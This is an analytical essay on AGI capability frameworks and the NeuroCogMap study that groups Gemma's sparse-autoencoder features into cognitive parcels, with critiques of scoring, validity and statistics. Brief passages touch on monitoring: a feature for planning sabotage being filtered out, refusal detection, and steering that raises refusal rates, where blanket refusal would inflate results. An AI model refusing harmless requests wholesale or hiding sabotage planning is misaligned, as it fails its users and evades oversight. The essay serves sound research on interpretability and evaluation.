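Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different list. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Researchers would give the same private tests to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system that beat 620 of 1,000 people on the memory tests would score 62% for memory. The framework doesn't fix weights for the faculties.

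Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. They find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in a post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Memory, from definition to score

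Three of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* concern memory. One of them, storage, is the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues divide storage into narrower abilities, describe tasks for each, and assign points. They specify the kinds of tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so an assessor can try new examples and judge the answers by hand.

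| Ability | Part | Example task | Points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Text | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Sound | Say whether two tone sequences match | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Vision | Answer a question about a long film | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| | Several senses | Track repeated images and sounds at once | 2 | 0 | 1 |
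| Storage | Associations | Name someone the user introduced yesterday | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Meaning | Describe the plot of a film seen last weekend | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Exact content | Repeat an address mentioned earlier today | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Fluency | List many uses of a pencil | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| | Accuracy | Avoid inventing a South African campaign for Napoleon | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are easy to misread without knowing what each category tests. GPT-4 received 2 of 10 points for working memory, which is full marks for text. The other eight points require sight or hearing, which the tested version didn't have. GPT-5 handles long documents better than GPT-4, but much of that improvement appears under reading and writing, because both models already had full marks for working memory in text.

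The two frameworks might also disagree about an agent that saves notes to a file. Burnell and colleagues define memory as storing and retrieving information over time, whatever the mechanism, and recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools. An agent that wrote down an address and found it the next day would therefore pass. Hendrycks and colleagues call some workarounds "capability contortions", such as using a very long context to compensate for missing storage, or a search tool for unreliable recall. They would prefer something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. But an assessor couldn't determine from the address task alone whether the agent used its parameters or a file.

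Averaging percentiles can hide large differences between a system's abilities. Suppose a system repeats digits better than anyone in the human sample but recalls yesterday's conversation worse than anyone. Its average percentile for memory would be near the middle, although it is far from average on both tests. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tests but suggest item response theory, which estimates ability from which questions someone gets right and how hard those questions are, though a single memory score would still hide the difference.

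### Sorting a model's features into parcels

Neuroscientists divide the cortex into parcels, which are regions whose parts respond similarly. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model into comparable parcels. These parcels have no physical location and can extend over several layers.

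They ran benchmark questions and answers through Gemma 2 2B and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each sentence of the answers. They then grouped features with similar responses. The cost of putting feature $j$ in parcel $p$ is

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01 \sum_\ell r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

where $z_j$ summarises the feature's responses, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average, $\ell_j$ is the feature's layer and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. As an invented example, take a feature in layer 10. One parcel matches it with a similarity of 0.90, but all its members are in layer 20, so the cost is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Another has a similarity of only 0.85 but sits entirely in layer 10, so the cost is 0.15 and the feature goes there.

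Before grouping, Sun and colleagues removed features that were active in fewer than 3% of the samples. This makes the clusters more reliable, but it would probably also remove a feature for something as rare as planning sabotage.

They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270 using a score. Clustering quality made up 40% of the score, and the other 60% depended on whether a language model could describe the parcels well and without overlap. The number therefore partly reflects how easy the parcels are to describe. The language model also named the parcels, with labels such as "Country Identification" and "Binary Fact-Check".

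Sun and colleagues used the descriptions to predict which parcels would be most active on 40 held-out datasets. These predictions were better than those made with random clusters, individual units or keywords. Three people also reviewed 60 of the descriptions without knowing the map's scores for them.

### Linking parcels to abilities

Sun and colleagues collected 45 capabilities, including verification and causal reasoning, from 5,683 conference papers on language models, along with the datasets that researchers use to test each one. They combined three kinds of evidence to link parcels to capabilities. About a quarter of a link's strength comes from how active the parcel is on the relevant datasets, and another quarter from how much the probability of correct answers changes when they steer the parcel. The remaining half comes from the similarity between the descriptions of the parcel and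 the capability. Similar descriptions can therefore produce a fairly strong link even if the parcel contributes little to the task.

When Sun and colleagues suppressed the parcels most strongly linked to a capability, the probability of correct answers fell further than when they suppressed unrelated parcels (P < 0.01). This supports the links, but less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers had already used steering effects to help choose them. A stricter test would establish the links on some datasets and measure the effects of suppression on others.

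Steering individual parcels also moved the model's answers towards the parcels' descriptions. However, the researchers kept each example's highest score across several steering strengths and left out examples in which the text didn't change. Both choices make the effect look larger. Scoring random groups of features in the same way would show how much larger.

The map also sorts the capabilities into four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application. To test whether lower levels support higher ones, Sun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Models trained on both looking up single facts and combining two facts became better at combining them than models given the same number of examples of combining alone. This is good evidence that one skill helps a model learn another, but it doesn't show that the parcels in Gemma form the same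 hierarchy.

To see whether parcels recur in other models, the researchers repeated the process with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They matched parcels by description and tested whether activity in one predicted activity in its partner on new text. Matched parcels corresponded much better than random pairs, and Sun and colleagues describe the organisation as partly shared. But the comparison with random pairs is a fairly easy test, because activity in two parcels that both respond to text about countries will rise and fall together even if one is used to recall facts and the other only detects the topic.

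### Predicting failures and brain activity

A map of this kind is more useful if it shows when a model will fail. Sun and colleagues compared true and false answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which asks for facts directly. The "Country Identification" parcel was more active during false answers on TruthfulQA but more active during true answers on NQ-Open, by almost the same amount, so it can't be used as a general sign of error. Sun and colleagues interpret the difference as two kinds of failure, in which the model retrieves associations without checking them on TruthfulQA and fails to coordinate several retrieval processes on NQ-Open.

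A classifier based on activity in parcels and capabilities, and on how they vary together, detected false answers across six datasets with an average AUROC of 0.681 in the smaller Gemma and 0.840 in the larger one. It did better than measures of the model's uncertainty, a method that checks whether repeated answers agree, and a conventional probe. The researchers selected the parcels and fitted the classifier on part of each dataset, then tested it on the rest, so the test used new examples of the same kinds of question.

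On harmful requests, the classifier distinguished refusals from compliance with an AUROC of about 0.99 in both models. But it used activations from the completed answer, and a person could usually tell from reading that answer whether the model had refused. Steering produced a more impressive result, raising the smaller model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. A model that refused everything would score 100% on that set, so the result needs a matching test on harmless requests.

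Sun and colleagues also used the parcels to predict brain activity. They took an existing dataset of brain scans from eight people listening to autobiographical stories. They ran the same stories through Gemma 2 2B, fitted a regression from parcel activity to the scans, and tested it on a held-out story. Across ten language-related regions, predicted and actual activity correlated at 0.407. With the same stories and fitting procedure, the model's ordinary activations gave 0.367, and an older model, BERT, gave 0.219.

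The parcels accounted for about 17% of the variation, compared with about 13% for ordinary activations. Part of the improvement may come from using 270 numbers instead of 2,304, since a regression with fewer inputs has less opportunity to fit noise. None of the five alternatives in the comparison used 270 random groups of the same features, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from the cognitive organisation or from having fewer inputs.

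### Do human ability categories fit models?

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is named for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the long validation of tests on humans can't establish this for machines. That validation leaves open whether adapted questions measure the same property, whether scores mean the same thing across architectures, and whether differences in tools and prompting make results impossible to compare.

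One reason for doubt is where the human categories come from. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. In a simple factor model, the correlation between two tests is

$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

where $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on a shared factor. If two memory tests have values of 0.8 and 0.7, their correlation is 0.56. Psychologists infer a separate memory factor when memory tests correlate with one another more strongly than their shared dependence on general ability would explain.

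Models differ from one another for other reasons, such as size and training data. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used in pretraining (Ilić and Gignac, 2024; Ren and others, 2024). If scores for memory and mathematics each correlate with computing power at 0.9 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.81, but the correlation will be zero among models trained with equal computing power. A strong general factor may therefore show only that larger training runs improve all the capabilities tested.

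These findings don't show that the human factors reappear in models. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite work by Jin and others (2025) that connects factor analysis of human cognition to AI capabilities, but they don't claim that their ten abilities form ten factors across models. They couldn't test this because their scores cover only two models, and any two abilities whose scores differ between two models are perfectly correlated. A proper test would need many models from different developers and would check whether the memory tests still group together after adjusting for computing power.

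Models can also pass or fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The cipher was equally hard in both cases, so a test made of ordinary sentences would partly measure how predictable the answers were. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion, and Ku and colleagues recommend doing the same for models. Rephrasing the questions helps separate the two.

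Comparing behavioural scores with internal maps is also difficult because the two can use the same name for different things. For one story, Sun and colleagues matched a parcel for recalling names and other entities to a brain region associated with episodic memory retrieval. But the episodic tasks in *A Definition of AGI* ask about events from earlier sessions, and Gemma 2 2B keeps nothing between sessions unless someone adds a separate store. The model could therefore have an "episodic" parcel and still score zero for episodic memory. Sun and colleagues themselves point out that information a person would have to remember may still be in a model's context, so the same task can require memory in a person but only retrieval in a model.

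### What a profile adds to a total

Defenders of common categories can reply that the categories don't need to be natural divisions of a model, because their main purpose is to expose uneven abilities. GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't show that it received every point for mathematics and none for long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a future model could reach 90% and still be unable to retain anything new, and recommend reporting the score for each category along with the total.

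They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits badly with adding up the scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each has at least one score of zero. That seems too harsh for models that are useful in many ways, so no single formula is clearly right. A developer choosing a model to write proofs would also want different weights from one choosing a long-term personal assistant.

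This is a good defence of using profiles as checklists. It is useful to know that an assistant forgets every user's preferences, even if "storage" isn't a factor across models. It is a weaker defence of drawing general conclusions from a category's name, as the example of GPT-4's working memory shows. Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by publishing the tasks and the scores for the narrow abilities.

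### Comparing internal measures with past scores

An internal measure is worth the extra work only if it predicts behaviour that past scores don't. The best evidence so far concerns people's choices rather than a model's own future scores. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to improve a standard account of how people make decisions in a two-step game. They gave it behavioural data alone in one version, and added an internal measure, summaries of parcel activity, in the other. Adding the summaries improved the fit on held-out players from two datasets. The average AIC, a measure of error that penalises extra parameters, fell from 268.73 to 262.45 in one dataset and from 473.53 to 465.95 in the other.

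A direct study could use several dozen open models from different families. For each one, the researchers would record its past score on memory tests, $s$, and an internal measure, $m$, such as how much its accuracy falls when they suppress the parcels linked to memory. They would then predict its score on new memory tasks in an unfamiliar format:

$$\hat{y} = a + b\,s + c\,m$$

They should fit this equation on some families and test it on others, then compare its errors with those of an equation that uses only the past score and the model's training compute. If $m$ lowers the average error only from 5 percentage points to 4.9, it is hardly worth measuring. Causal tracing gave a similarly small gain when Hase and colleagues used it to predict editing success. They should also repeat the test with randomly chosen parcels, because the map helps only if the parcels linked to memory do better.

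The hardest part would be ensuring that $m$ means the same thing in every model, since the current method matches parcels largely by their descriptions. A study of one model avoids this problem by predicting which individual questions the model will get wrong. Sun and colleagues have already compared their detector with uncertainty measures and probes, but they still need to compare it with a baseline that uses the model's past accuracy on similar questions. They could also train the detector on TruthfulQA and test it on NQ-Open, where the reversal in the "Country Identification" parcel would probably cause errors.

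Even a measure that passed these tests might be mislabeled. If the effect of suppressing the "memory" parcels predicts scores on new reasoning tasks as accurately as scores on new memory tasks, it probably measures the model's general ability.
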